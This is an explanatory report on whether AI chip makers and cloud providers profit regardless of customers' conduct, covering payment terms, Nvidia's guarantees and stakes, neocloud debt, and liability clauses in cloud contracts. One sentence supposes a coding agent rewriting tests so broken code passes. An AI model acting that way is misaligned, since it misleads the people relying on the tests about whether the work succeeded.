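# Do AI chip makers and cloud providers profit whatever their customers do, and how does that affect their safety incentives?

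## How are chip makers and cloud providers paid for AI?

Artificial intelligence needs a great deal of computing power, which most organisations that use AI buy or rent. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. The same sort of chip then runs the finished model each time somebody uses it, which is called inference. Chip makers sell these processors. Cloud providers buy them in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out time on them. Both are called infrastructure providers, to distinguish them from the companies that train AI models (developers) and the companies that use a model in a product or service (deployers).

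So far, supplying hardware for AI has been a surer way to make money than building AI. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) found in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that chip companies had taken in substantial revenue, while the makers of models and applications still faced basic questions about how they would turn a profit. Critics could argue that companies supplying computing power get paid whether the AI does good or harm, and so have little reason to care which. Whether that is fair depends first on who pays whom and when payments become final.

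### From the chip factory to the user

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation "upstream" of another, and the other "downstream", if the first supplies something that materially helps the second do its AI work. Nvidia, which designs the GPUs that most of the industry uses, is far upstream, but it has suppliers of its own. In its annual report, Nvidia (2026) names the Taiwanese firm TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as makers of its silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as sources of memory, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test the finished products. Nvidia pays all of these firms, and it must commit the money well before its own sales. By November 2026 its supply commitments were $390 billion, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*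 (2026), a summary of a company filing.

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data centre products in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Of this, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, the handful of giant companies that run data centres around the world. The other $47.5 billion came from all other customers, including industrial firms and "neoclouds", which are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, noted on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that governments buy too. Fortune (2026) reported that Kress also expected the leading AI developers to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. Some of those developers buy chips directly. Others use them through a cloud company, in which case Nvidia may have no sales contract with the firm that trains a model on its chips.

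AI developers pay the cloud companies. For example, contracts with OpenAI, Meta and the French developer Poolside drove the growth in CoreWeave's order book that Fortune (2025) described. Developers charge deployers, typically by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Deployers charge their users a subscription, show them advertisements, or give the product away for a time in the hope of making money later.

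For example, a lawyer might pay a monthly fee for an AI research tool. The company behind the tool pays an AI developer for each question the developer's model answers. The developer pays a cloud provider for the use of its GPUs, which the cloud provider paid Nvidia for months or perhaps years earlier. If the tool then invents a precedent and the lawyer's client loses a case, Nvidia and the cloud provider have already been paid.

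### When the money is earned

Nvidia earns most of its income through the simplest arrangement, outright sale. It counts the revenue when control of the product passes to the buyer. Payment is due shortly after delivery, though customers took an average of 51 days to pay in the quarter to January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. Nvidia can lose some of that money afterwards in only a few ways. Where buyers have a right to return goods, it sets aside an allowance based on past return rates. It also gives a warranty of one to three years, under which it repairs or replaces hardware with manufacturing defects or failed components. A working GPU used for fraud is not defective under that warranty. If a court ordered Nvidia to compensate the fraud victims, the company would record a new loss once it judged the loss probable and could estimate it, but the original sale would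 stand.

In the October quarter, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, was 74.8%, or roughly $87 billion. Operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion. Net income, after tax and other items, was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Revenue did not depend on what customers did with the chips they had already received. Profit is a little less insulated, because it also includes gains and losses on Nvidia's shares in other companies. Those gains were $15.9 billion in the quarter to 26 April, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

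On Nvidia's August call, Kress described the company's growth forecast as limited by supply, meaning that customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could get made. A seller in that position can probably turn away a buyer that raises safety concerns at little cost, since somebody else will take the chips. Turning buyers away may cost a good deal more once the shortage ends.

Under rental by use, which CoreWeave calls "on-demand access", customers pay by the hour for the computing they use, much as they pay for metered electricity. If harm comes to light later, the provider keeps the fees it has already earned, but it can lose future ones, because a deployer that withdraws a product after a scandal stops renting at once. Metered billing therefore gives the provider an interest in its customers staying in business, which falls short of an interest in safety. An hour of GPU time costs the same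 whether the customer uses it to write scam messages or to read X-rays, and a scammer who rents more hours brings in more revenue. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that inference had overtaken training as the dominant kind of AI computing, so demand for hardware now rises largely with the volume of use, whether beneficial or harmful.

Large customers usually sign stricter "take-or-pay" contracts, which reserve a fixed amount of capacity for several years and charge for it whether or not the customer uses it. Most of CoreWeave's customers buy this way, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that listed US companies must file, and the contracts ran for about five years on average. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had $60.7 billion of "remaining performance obligations" under these contracts, meaning capacity that customers had ordered but it had not yet delivered, up from $15.1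 billion a year earlier. Its "backlog", a somewhat wider measure that adds other revenue it expects from its contracts, had reached $132.5 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the provider earns its fee gradually as it makes capacity available, whether or not the customer uses it. The customer therefore bears the cost of a safety pause. Suppose a developer finds that a model in training has begun to behave dangerously and wants to stop for three months. On a metered plan, stopping would save the developer money and cost the cloud provider revenue. On a take-or-pay plan, the provider loses nothing, so it has no financial reason to object. But the developer saves nothing either, and paying for several thousand idle GPUs gives it a reason to start using them again.

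Fees for past months are as final as a metered bill, but fees for future months depend on the customer's ability to pay and on any rights the contract gives either side to end it. Some providers reduce that risk by asking for cash up front. Global Data Center Hub, an industry newsletter, reported in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) that customers had advanced CoreWeave $2.1 billion in a single quarter and that the company expected prepayments of $9 billion. CoreWeave still has to deliver the capacity, but a customer that has paid in advance cannot easily leave it with an unpaid bill.

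Neoclouds can bring in large revenues and still lose money. CoreWeave builds its data centres largely with borrowed money, and lenders accept its take-or-pay contracts as support for the loans. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $3.66 billion, paid $846 million in net interest and lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave therefore needs every large contract to run its full course, and cutting off a customer over safety would hurt it far more than it would hurt Nvidia. Nvidia sometimes remains financially exposed after a sale, though. For some neoclouds, it guarantees to pay for a minimum share of the capacity and takes a cut of the rental income above that level.

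### Costs that fall outside the deal

The two main forms of harm are misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system on purpose, such as generating a fake nude image of a classmate and passing it round the school. Nearly every US state has passed a law against such images (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Misalignment means that the AI system itself pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent to fix a program until it passes its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. The distinction matters to a cloud provider because checking who the customer is can help against misuse, but an honest customer can run a misaligned system without knowing it.

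The classmate in the first example signed nothing and received no money from the companies involved. Economists call this kind of damage an external cost because it falls on people outside the deal that caused it. Suppose a cloud provider spends $60 to supply computing that it rents out for $100, and the computing is worth $150 to the customer. The provider gains $40 and the customer gains $50. If the work also does $500 of damage to a stranger, the world is $410 worse off, but neither party has a financial reason to stop. If the law makes one of them pay the $500, the deal won't go ahead, which is the right outcome. Gertz and Kilcrease want legislators to settle liability for AI incidents in advance so that the costs "do not become national security externalities".

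Whether someone is outside a deal depends on the deal. A chatbot's subscriber has a contract with the company that runs the chatbot, and can complain to it, cancel, or perhaps sue. The same subscriber has no contract with the cloud provider two steps up the supply chain. The further upstream a company is, the fewer AI users it has contracts with, and a chip maker has contracts with almost none of them.

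The complaint about infrastructure providers makes two claims. The first is that they get paid whatever their customers do, which can be checked against accounts, contracts and court decisions. The second is that they consequently care too little about safety, meaning less than they would if they had to pay for the damage themselves. The second claim does not follow automatically from the first, because a supplier that has already been paid may still worry about regulation or about the public turning against AI. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, for example, lists the continued adoption of AI in society among the things its growth depends on. Disproving the first claim would not disprove the second either. A provider can lose a lot of money when a customer goes bankrupt and still be indifferent to the harm that customer does, because AI companies can fail for ordinary commercial reasons and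 can do a lot of damage while solvent.

### Few companies only supply

Some suppliers only sell computing, as described so far, but the biggest also provide AI models. Cen and colleagues, who mapped links among about 9,700 organisations, argue that the industry looks more like a network than a chain. Their starting list of 36 major AI model providers includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alibaba and Huawei, all of which also sell chips or rent out computing.

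Google combines the most roles. It designs its own AI chips, rents out computing through Google Cloud, trains the Gemini models, uses them in its own products, and owns part of a rival developer, Anthropic. Amazon rents out computing through Amazon Web Services, trains its own models and also holds shares in Anthropic. Microsoft does much the same, with its Azure cloud and a stake in OpenAI. SpaceX runs some of the largest AI data centres and has owned the developer xAI since February 2026. Nvidia sells to Google's parent company, Amazon and Microsoft, but also counts them as competitors because they design chips. Nvidia also rents cloud computing to support its own research, under multi-year agreements that totalled $27 billion in January 2026.

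Nvidia has also been moving downstream. It publishes open models, which anybody can download and modify, and writes in its annual report that they "activate demand across the entire stack". People who use a free model need hardware to run it. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and data. If the purchase goes through, the leading seller of AI chips will also run the site where many people get their models, including versions altered by others. Nvidia would then deal with the people who upload those models, which a chip seller does not, and its reputation could suffer if one of the models turned out to be dangerous. It would also have another reason to want free models to spread.

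Even CoreWeave, which comes closer to simply renting out computing power, has bought several AI software firms, including Weights & Biases, whose tools developers use to train and refine their models. The description "detached supplier" fits TSMC best, since it makes the wafers and doesn't deal with the people who use chatbots. It fits CoreWeave fairly well but hardly fits Google. When one of Google's own models does harm, Google is the developer and often the deployer too, so it can't claim that it only supplied the computing power.

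## What would they lose if their customers failed or caused a disaster?

A provider that has collected its fees can still lose money if a customer fails or causes a disaster. The customer may be unable to pay later bills, and any shares the provider owns in it may lose value. A scandal may turn the public against AI or lead a government to restrict it, which would reduce the provider's sales. A court may also order the provider to compensate people the customer harmed.

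Some of these losses have nothing to do with safety. Demand risk is the danger that AI earns too little for customers to keep buying, or to pay for what they have already ordered. Harm risk is the danger that a provider loses money because an AI system hurt somebody. A provider can limit demand risk by picking customers with sound finances and popular products, but only harm risk gives it a reason to care whether those products harm people. The two risks can overlap, since a bad enough disaster would bankrupt a developer that buys from the provider.

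### Invoices, rent and guarantees

Nvidia has recently taken on a good deal of its customers' financial risk, including unpaid invoices. Customers owed it $63.1 billion on 26 July 2026, up from $38.5 billion in January, according to its quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026). That is about 60 days of sales. Nvidia gives some customers with strong credit ratings extra time to pay for very large orders.

Nvidia has also promised to cover part of some customers' rent. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that, as of that date, Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under these guarantees but had not yet paid anything. Up to $105 billion of that is for a single campus in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy is building data centres to lease to OpenAI. The leases cover 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, which needs about as much electricity as four large nuclear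 reactors produce.

Nvidia's filing describes limits on the guarantee that the headline figure doesn't show. SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, and the guarantee for each phase generally takes effect only when that phase's lease begins. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. After a guarantee takes effect, Nvidia would have to pay only if the tenant defaulted in certain ways, and it would owe only defined portions of the rent and power bills. The amount it could owe on each phase should shrink over the 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

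If OpenAI ran out of money in 2027, no lease would have started, so Nvidia would owe nothing under the Ohio guarantees. If OpenAI failed later, with three of the nine phases running, Nvidia could owe at most about $35 billion, assuming each phase carried an equal share of the cap, less any reduction already made. Nvidia could take over the leases itself, ask the landlord to look for another tenant or start a sale. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but that promise may not be worth much if OpenAI has just defaulted.

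Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The filing ties the start to the lease, which comes later. Either way, Nvidia would owe nothing under the guarantee if a campus stalled early. Kress had reportedly cut the deal from $250 billion.

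In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia said in the filing that AI developers and neoclouds currently lack the credit standing to finance the infrastructure they need. By backing them with its own credit, Nvidia sells chips that they otherwise could not house.

Nvidia supports neoclouds by committing to rent capacity on the hardware they buy from it, typically for six years. A neocloud can take the capacity back to sell to customers who will pay more, and Nvidia's commitment falls as those customers use it. If no such customers appear, Nvidia has to buy the capacity and find a use for it. These commitments came to $36 billion in July. Nvidia had also signed data centre leases worth $20 billion that it intends to hand over to other companies.

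Some of this support goes to companies that other investors have turned down. Dina (2026) reported in *Huang*, an article for The Next Web, that Nvidia was in talks to back the neocloud Firmus after Firmus's stock market flotation failed. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia's role to that of a central bank.

The table sets these exposures beside Nvidia's shareholdings. The guarantee ceiling is the October figure and the rest are from July.

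| What Nvidia has at stake | Amount | How it would lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invoices | $63.1 billion | A buyer cannot pay for hardware it has received |
| Guarantees | Up to $118 billion | A customer defaults on its data centre lease |
| Promises to rent capacity from neoclouds | $36 billion | Neither the neocloud nor Nvidia can use or resell the capacity |
| Leases meant for other companies | $20 billion | Nobody takes them over |
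| Shares in other companies | $99 billion | The shares fall |

Nothing in the right-hand column depends on whether anyone was hurt. Nvidia owes the same amount whether a tenant stops paying rent because too few people subscribed to its chatbot or because it lost a ruinous lawsuit. Nvidia owes nothing if the chatbot does terrible damage but the tenant keeps paying.

### Could Nvidia afford it?

If Nvidia lost every dollar it has guaranteed, with no tax relief and nothing recovered, the loss would equal about 1.8 quarters of profit, based on the October quarter's net income of $65.3 billion. Everything in the table adds up to about $336 billion, or a little over five quarters of profit. Losses that large would be awful for shareholders, but these figures are maximums, and the guarantees would fall due over many years. In the October quarter alone, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders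 through dividends and share purchases.

This comparison understates Nvidia's possible losses because it assumes that the company would keep earning $65.3 billion a quarter while its customers collapsed. EconoTimes reported Kress's estimate that major AI developers will provide about 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2026. In August, Kress forecast that they will provide about 25% of its business the following year. At October's level of sales, 25% of revenue is about $29 billion every three months, or roughly $22 billion after the cost of the products. If those developers stopped buying and nobody replaced them, the lost gross profit would exceed the whole guarantee ceiling in less than a year and a half.

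Kress said in August that the risk from investing in partners is "limited" because Nvidia's platform is "fungible and durable", Fortune reported. In other words, chips meant for one customer can go to another. That should protect Nvidia if OpenAI fails for reasons of its own, such as bad management, while other companies are queuing for chips. It would help less if OpenAI fails because people will not pay enough for AI, since weak demand would also hurt the companies that might have taken the chips. The guarantee is most likely to cost Nvidia money when replacement tenants are scarce and its own sales are falling.

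Nvidia would also have to pay its suppliers. It has $390 billion of supply commitments, more than three times the guarantee ceiling, and warned in the filing that it may be unable to reduce them if demand disappoints. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The money at risk if AI sells badly is therefore several times the $118 billion reported in headlines.

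### Loans that rest on the chips

Lenders who finance data centres are also at risk. In chip-backed debt, the borrower pledges its AI chips as collateral, usually along with the rental contracts that will pay for them. If the borrower defaults, the lender can seize the chips and rent or sell them. This is much like a mortgage, except that houses usually hold their value for decades, while faster GPUs come out every year or two.

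Nvidia has begun to take on part of that risk too. In August it signed preliminary agreements with large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The investors are Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. They would decide which projects to fund and put up the money. For part of some projects, Nvidia may choose to give "limited residual-value support", which means covering some of the shortfall if the equipment is worth less than planned. For example, if a lender expected a set of chips to be worth $30 million at the end of a loan and they sold for only $10 million, Nvidia might pay some of the missing $20 million.

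Critics call such arrangements circular financing, because Nvidia's money or credit helps customers buy Nvidia's products. Kress rejects the label and told analysts that "we're not making loans". Outside investors do make the loans, and they judge each deal for themselves. But where Nvidia guarantees the rent or the resale value, it bears some of the loss if the customer fails.

Some neoclouds depend heavily on debt backed by their GPUs. A lender that seizes the GPUs recovers less if their price has fallen, whether because customers lost interest or because a government suspended large AI models after a catastrophe. These companies therefore have a lot to lose from a disaster that shuts down AI services, but almost nothing to lose from a fraud that leaves demand for computing unchanged.

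If a criminal rented GPUs, paid the neocloud on time and used a model that imitates the voices of people's relatives to steal $200 million from pensioners, no lease would go into default, the chips would keep their value and share prices need not move. If attackers used AI to cut off a large city's electricity for a week, and several governments responded by suspending the most capable models, developers could stop paying rent, data centres would stand idle, and almost every exposure in the table would turn into a loss. Providers therefore have a large financial interest in avoiding the blackout and almost none in avoiding the fraud. Even in a blackout, they would lose only their own money, while the city would bear the harm from the blackout.

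### When the supplier owns part of the customer

Owning shares in a developer ties a provider's fortunes to it more directly than a sales contract does. In July, Nvidia owned $99 billion of shares in other companies and had conditionally promised to invest another $25 billion. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July, and The Next Web put Nvidia's total investment in leading AI developers at roughly $50 billion. Its gains on shares over those six months were $23.7 billion, about a sixth of its profit before tax. If the $99 billion holding lost half its value, the loss would equal about three-quarters of Nvidia's net income in the October quarter.

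Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a stake the companies valued at about $135 billion. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and sell it cloud services. Each of the three could lose both an investment and a customer if the developer it has invested in failed.

Owning shares in a customer, unlike collecting rental fees from it, exposes a provider to some of the risk that the customer causes harm. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay $10 billion to people its products had injured, and OpenAI could pay, a holder of 27% would lose roughly $2.7 billion in share value. A cloud provider without shares would bear none of that cost. The complaint that infrastructure providers profit whatever happens is therefore too sweeping on this point, at least for those that invest in their customers.

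However, the stake is a weak substitute for liability. Harm that the developer doesn't pay for, because nobody sues or because it successfully disputes the claim, does not reduce the value of the shares much unless customers leave. Shareholders also share in the gains from releasing a product early. Suppose that releasing a model three months sooner would earn a developer an extra $4 billion and cause $6 billion of harm, of which the developer would probably have to pay $1 billion. The 27% shareholder would come out about $800 million ahead. It would have the same reason as the developer to prefer the early release, because neither would bear the other $5 billion of harm.

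Accounting can also delay the reporting of losses. Nvidia values its shares in listed companies at the market price, but it carries its shares in private companies at cost unless it has good reason to judge that they have lost value, or similar shares trade at a different price. In July, $51.2 billion of its holdings were in private companies. If a private developer had a serious safety failure, Nvidia might not change the value in its accounts until the developer's next funding round.

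### Backlogs that depend on a few developers

Cloud providers generally have less money in guarantees and more in buildings. Nvidia put the cloud industry's backlog above $2 trillion on its August earnings call, and EconoTimes put it at $2.5 trillion in November. Providers would not lose all of that if a big customer failed. Suppose a customer with a five-year, $100 billion contract goes bankrupt after one year. The cloud company has collected $20 billion and will not collect the other $80 billion, but it also avoids the cost of chips and electricity it has not yet bought, and it can rent the finished data centres to somebody else. Its loss is the money it has already spent and cannot recover from new tenants.

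The loss could still be very large. In August, Nvidia expected the five largest cloud companies to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027 on data centres and other long-lived assets. The companies spend much of this money before their customers pay them.

Cloud providers face more risk when a few developers account for much of their backlog. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or roughly $280 billion. A single developer's failure would hurt Microsoft, but it has a large and profitable software business to fall back on. CoreWeave already loses money and has no such business, so the same kind of failure could threaten its survival.

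That dependence leads a cloud provider to monitor the developer to some extent, since it will want to see the developer's accounts and sales forecasts. But relying on one customer also makes it harder for the provider to press that customer on safety. A company that gets nearly half its orders from one customer will hesitate to suspend that customer's service over a risk that may never materialise, because the suspension would certainly cause the commercial damage that an incident only might cause. That calculation would change only if the harm was likely to destroy the customer altogether, and even then the provider might well prefer to keep the matter quiet and help the customer fix it.

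### Backlash and new rules

Politics can also hurt infrastructure providers, even if no customer goes bankrupt. Nvidia wrote in its July filing that concerns about others using AI against governments' interests, including misuse, had already led to restrictions on products that train and run AI models, and could lead to more. It also wrote that the European Union's AI Act and new state laws could delay new systems that use its products or reduce the number of its customers. Local opposition could stop data centres from being built.

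The largest restrictions so far are US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. In 2026 Nvidia had US licences to sell small amounts of a chip called the H200 to particular Chinese customers, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus chips and orders, and its H200 shipments were less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the July quarter. These restrictions show how much a government can take away from a chip maker, but they are weaker evidence about harm to individuals. The US government was mainly concerned with what China might do with advanced computing, so Nvidia could have lost those sales even if it had screened every private customer perfectly.

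A public AI disaster might cause broader losses. New orders for nuclear reactors in the United States were already falling, and they dried up around the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A similar drop in demand for AI ought to worry companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to chips and data centres. This risk is probably the best argument that infrastructure providers have a financial interest in safety even if no court ever holds them responsible.

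That interest affects large companies more than small ones. Suppose a screening programme would cost $10 million a year and reduce by one percentage point the yearly chance of a backlash that would cost the industry $10 billion. The programme would save the industry $100 million a year on average. A neocloud with 2% of the market would save only $2 million, so it would lose money by paying for the programme alone. A company with 60% of the market would save $60 million, so it would gain even if it paid the whole cost. On this reasoning, Nvidia has more cause to worry about the reputation of AI than a small cloud company does. But Nvidia sells hardware and does not see what most users do with it, while the small company may be renting computing to the person who causes the backlash.

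A company can also protect its sales from a backlash by spending money on preventing harm or on persuading politicians that new rules are unnecessary, and persuasion may be cheaper. In describing AI regulation to its investors, Nvidia lists the costs of compliance, delay and lost customers. That is appropriate, since that part of the filing is meant to warn shareholders about what could reduce profits. But fear of regulation gives a company a reason to want fewer rules as well as fewer disasters, and it is hard to tell from outside which motive will be stronger.

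### What a share price can tell us

Share prices are a rough guide to what investors think could hurt these companies. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, about five times its current guarantee ceiling. The usual explanation is that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a strong model that it had apparently trained cheaply, which made investors wonder whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought. No one had been hurt and no customer had defaulted, and Nvidia's revenue continued to grow quickly afterwards.

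Such falls in the share price matter to Nvidia's managers because the company pays much of its staff's income in shares. In July it still had $19.4 billion of share-based pay to record as an expense as employees earned it. If safety incidents reliably pushed the price down, managers would have a personal reason to prevent them, even without a court order.

Testing whether investors price harm requires an event study. Researchers estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved that day, given the wider market, and attribute the difference to the news. The method works best when the news is sudden and clearly dated, as the DeepSeek release more or less was. AI safety incidents often come out gradually. A company may disclose in October something that happened in July, and outsiders may argue for weeks about how serious it was. An incident can also land on the same day as quarterly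 results or a change in interest rates. Investors might also buy Nvidia's shares after a safety scare if they expected developers to buy more computing power to monitor their systems. One incident would therefore not be enough to establish how investors price harm, whether or not shares fell.

Investors in a chip maker care about its future profits, so a fall in its share price after an AI disaster would mean that they expected fewer sales, more regulation or perhaps lawsuits. If a disaster killed people but didn't change these expectations, investors would have no financial reason to sell.

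### What companies tell investors about lawsuits

The most direct way a customer's disaster could hurt a supplier is through an order to pay damages. But the lawsuits Nvidia described in detail in its July filing come from shareholders, who allege that the company and some of its executives misled them in 2017 and 2018 about how much demand for its GPUs depended on cryptocurrency mining. In March 2026 a court allowed one case to proceed on behalf of a large class of investors. Nvidia has not set aside any money for these cases because it considers a loss possible but not probable. It also mentions other, routine legal actions, which it does not expect to seriously affect its finances.

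The cryptocurrency case is a precedent for AI. Miners bought a great many GPUs for a use that many people thought wasteful, and then demand fell. The resulting claims came from investors who said they had lost money on Nvidia's shares, and did not concern harm that the miners had done to anyone else. If the AI boom ends badly, Nvidia may again face its biggest lawsuits from its own shareholders, over what it told them about demand.

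Companies warn investors about liability for AI itself. Nvidia warned in its annual report for the year to January 2025 that AI products with unintended consequences could damage its reputation or expose it to legal liability. Microsoft's annual reports contain a similar warning about the development and use of AI. Microsoft builds AI into its own software, so it would face much of this risk as a developer or deployer even if it didn't rent out computers. CoreWeave's warning about society's adoption of AI concerns its growth rather than its liability.

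Lawyers draft these warnings broadly, partly because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder for shareholders to sue when the risk comes true. A warning is therefore weak evidence that managers are worried. The accounts are somewhat better evidence, since a probable loss has to appear there. In July, Nvidia had set aside $2.9 billion for product returns and warranty repairs, and nothing for the lawsuits it described. Only one passage in its July risk warnings, on export controls, comes close to making it responsible for what customers do. Nvidia could face penalties if its chips reach a forbidden buyer, even without its knowledge. Whether it could also lose money when a permitted buyer hurts somebody depends on the law of negligence and product liability.

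## Who pays for harm under current contracts?

Contracts for computing power usually set out how the buyer and seller will divide the cost if something goes wrong. Most customers accept the provider's standard terms, while the largest negotiate their own. The two clauses that matter most are the liability cap, which limits what one party can owe the other, and the indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses or legal costs. Providers also publish acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses of their services.

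These clauses apply only between the companies that signed them. If a hospital runs a diagnostic tool on rented servers, its contract with the cloud provider covers what the two owe each other, but not what either owes a patient whom the tool misdiagnoses.

### Standard terms

AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, generally limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that caused the problem, under a customer agreement last revised on 1 June. A customer that spends $2 million a year with AWS, but only $300,000 on the service that failed, could recover at most $300,000. Google Cloud uses the same 12-month formula and limits liability for free services to $5,000. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), which apply to customers without a negotiated contract, also limit its liability to 12 months' payments.

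In its software licence, Nvidia (2026) limits each side's liability to 12 months' payments for paid products and to $100 for free ones. Its *Terms of Sale* (2025), which cover purchases from its online shop, limit its total liability to the price of the goods. Big data centre buyers don't order from that shop, but Nvidia's general hardware warranty sets the same limit.

The cap matters only for losses that the customer can claim. All of these terms exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses, and most explicitly exclude lost profits too. If a cloud service fails for a day, the value of the missing service is a direct loss, but an online shop's lost sales are usually consequential. If the customer had to compensate an injured person, lawyers can argue about whether that payment is a direct or consequential loss, so the customer might recover much less than the cap. CoreWeave excludes consequential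 losses even in claims for personal injury or property damage.

Local law can override some of these terms. For hardware sold in the UK and the European Economic Area, Nvidia accepts that it cannot limit its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. In September 2025, AWS added wording to its indemnity and liability clauses to acknowledge legal limits.

The indemnities mostly go the other way, from customer to provider. AWS customers must cover its losses from any third-party claim over their own or their end users' use of its services, and the liability cap does not apply. They must also pay AWS's hourly rates for the time its staff spend answering subpoenas in such cases. CoreWeave's customers must cover claims arising from any use of their accounts, and CoreWeave gives them no indemnity in return. The cause of the harm makes little difference. An AWS customer must cover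 AWS's losses whether a fraudster uses the customer's chatbot to rob people or the chatbot goes wrong on its own.

Nvidia's software customers must defend it against claims about anything they build with the software, including its output. The liability cap applies to this obligation unless customers break the licence's rules, which include obeying the law. Google's customers must indemnify it when they break its use rules, a narrower obligation than AWS customers have.

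Acceptable-use policies mainly target misuse. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans fraud, malware, sexual images shared without consent, and content that endangers public health, among other things. Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) bans any unlawful use, such as illegal surveillance. Nvidia's sale terms also forbid buyers from passing products to anyone they have reason to know will use them to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These rules do less to address misalignment. CoreWeave can act against a customer that breaks its policy by accident, but it does not require customers to test a model for dangerous behaviour before running it. Nvidia only "encourages" customers to take reasonable measures against harm.

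Providers treat safety-critical uses separately. Google Cloud (2020) bans "High Risk Activities", meaning uses where a failure could kill or injure people or do serious damage, such as air traffic control. In its terms for US government customers, Google Cloud (2019) let the customer take the risk but made it solely liable for the results. Nvidia's software licence warns that the company has not tested or certified the software for "critical applications", which include medical, military and self-driving systems. Nvidia also disclaims liability for these uses to the customer "or any third party", although third parties have not agreed to that. In a notice to hardware buyers, it refuses liability for use in medical, military, aircraft or life-support equipment.

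ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found in October that Google had extended both its use restrictions and the customer's indemnity to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A customer that uses an agent for a forbidden high-risk task must therefore cover Google if somebody sues.

Cloud providers' contracts give them broad powers to cut off customers. AWS may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's activity threatens anyone's security, may be fraudulent or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It can also end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. CoreWeave may suspend or terminate a customer when it decides in good faith that the customer has broken CoreWeave's policy, but it doesn't promise to do so. It also "reserves the right, but has no obligation" to investigate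 violations it knows about.

Cancelling a customer's reserved capacity over a violation can cost CoreWeave money, because it must refund the unused part of the price, after recalculating the used part at its on-demand rates. Google, meanwhile, can now act sooner to protect its own income. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), since September it has been able to suspend some customers immediately because they might not pay, before they have missed a payment.

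Nvidia can refuse an order, but it has no service to suspend once the buyer has the chip. It has some control over its software, because it can audit customers' records and end the licence of a customer who uses the software to break the law, usually after giving 30 days to fix the problem. But the software runs on the customer's own machines, so Nvidia relies on the customer to stop using it and delete its copies.

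The table compares the terms that most customers get.

| Contract and version | Most the provider can owe the customer | Who covers outsiders' claims | Safety-critical uses | Ending service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, June 2026 | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | Customer, for any use; AWS, for claims that its services infringe intellectual property | No specific clause in the main agreement | Immediate suspension for listed risks; 30 days' notice without a reason |
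| Google Cloud, revised October 2026 | 12 months' fees; $5,000 for free services | Customer, for breaches of the use rules; Google, for intellectual property | Forbidden | Suspension for breaches or risk of non-payment |
| CoreWeave, June 2022 | 12 months' payments | Customer, for any use | No specific clause | Suspension or termination if CoreWeave decides the customer broke its policy |
| Nvidia software, May 2026 | 12 months' payments; $100 for free software | Customer, for anything built with it; Nvidia, for intellectual property | Customer's responsibility | Licence ends after a breach, usually with 30 days to fix it |
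| Nvidia online shop, October 2025 | Price paid | Buyer, for any use | No specific clause | None after delivery |

Microsoft's standard Azure agreement is similar. It limits liability for a subscription to 12 months' payments and excludes indirect losses. Customers also promise to defend Microsoft against claims that their use of a product broke the law or harmed somebody.

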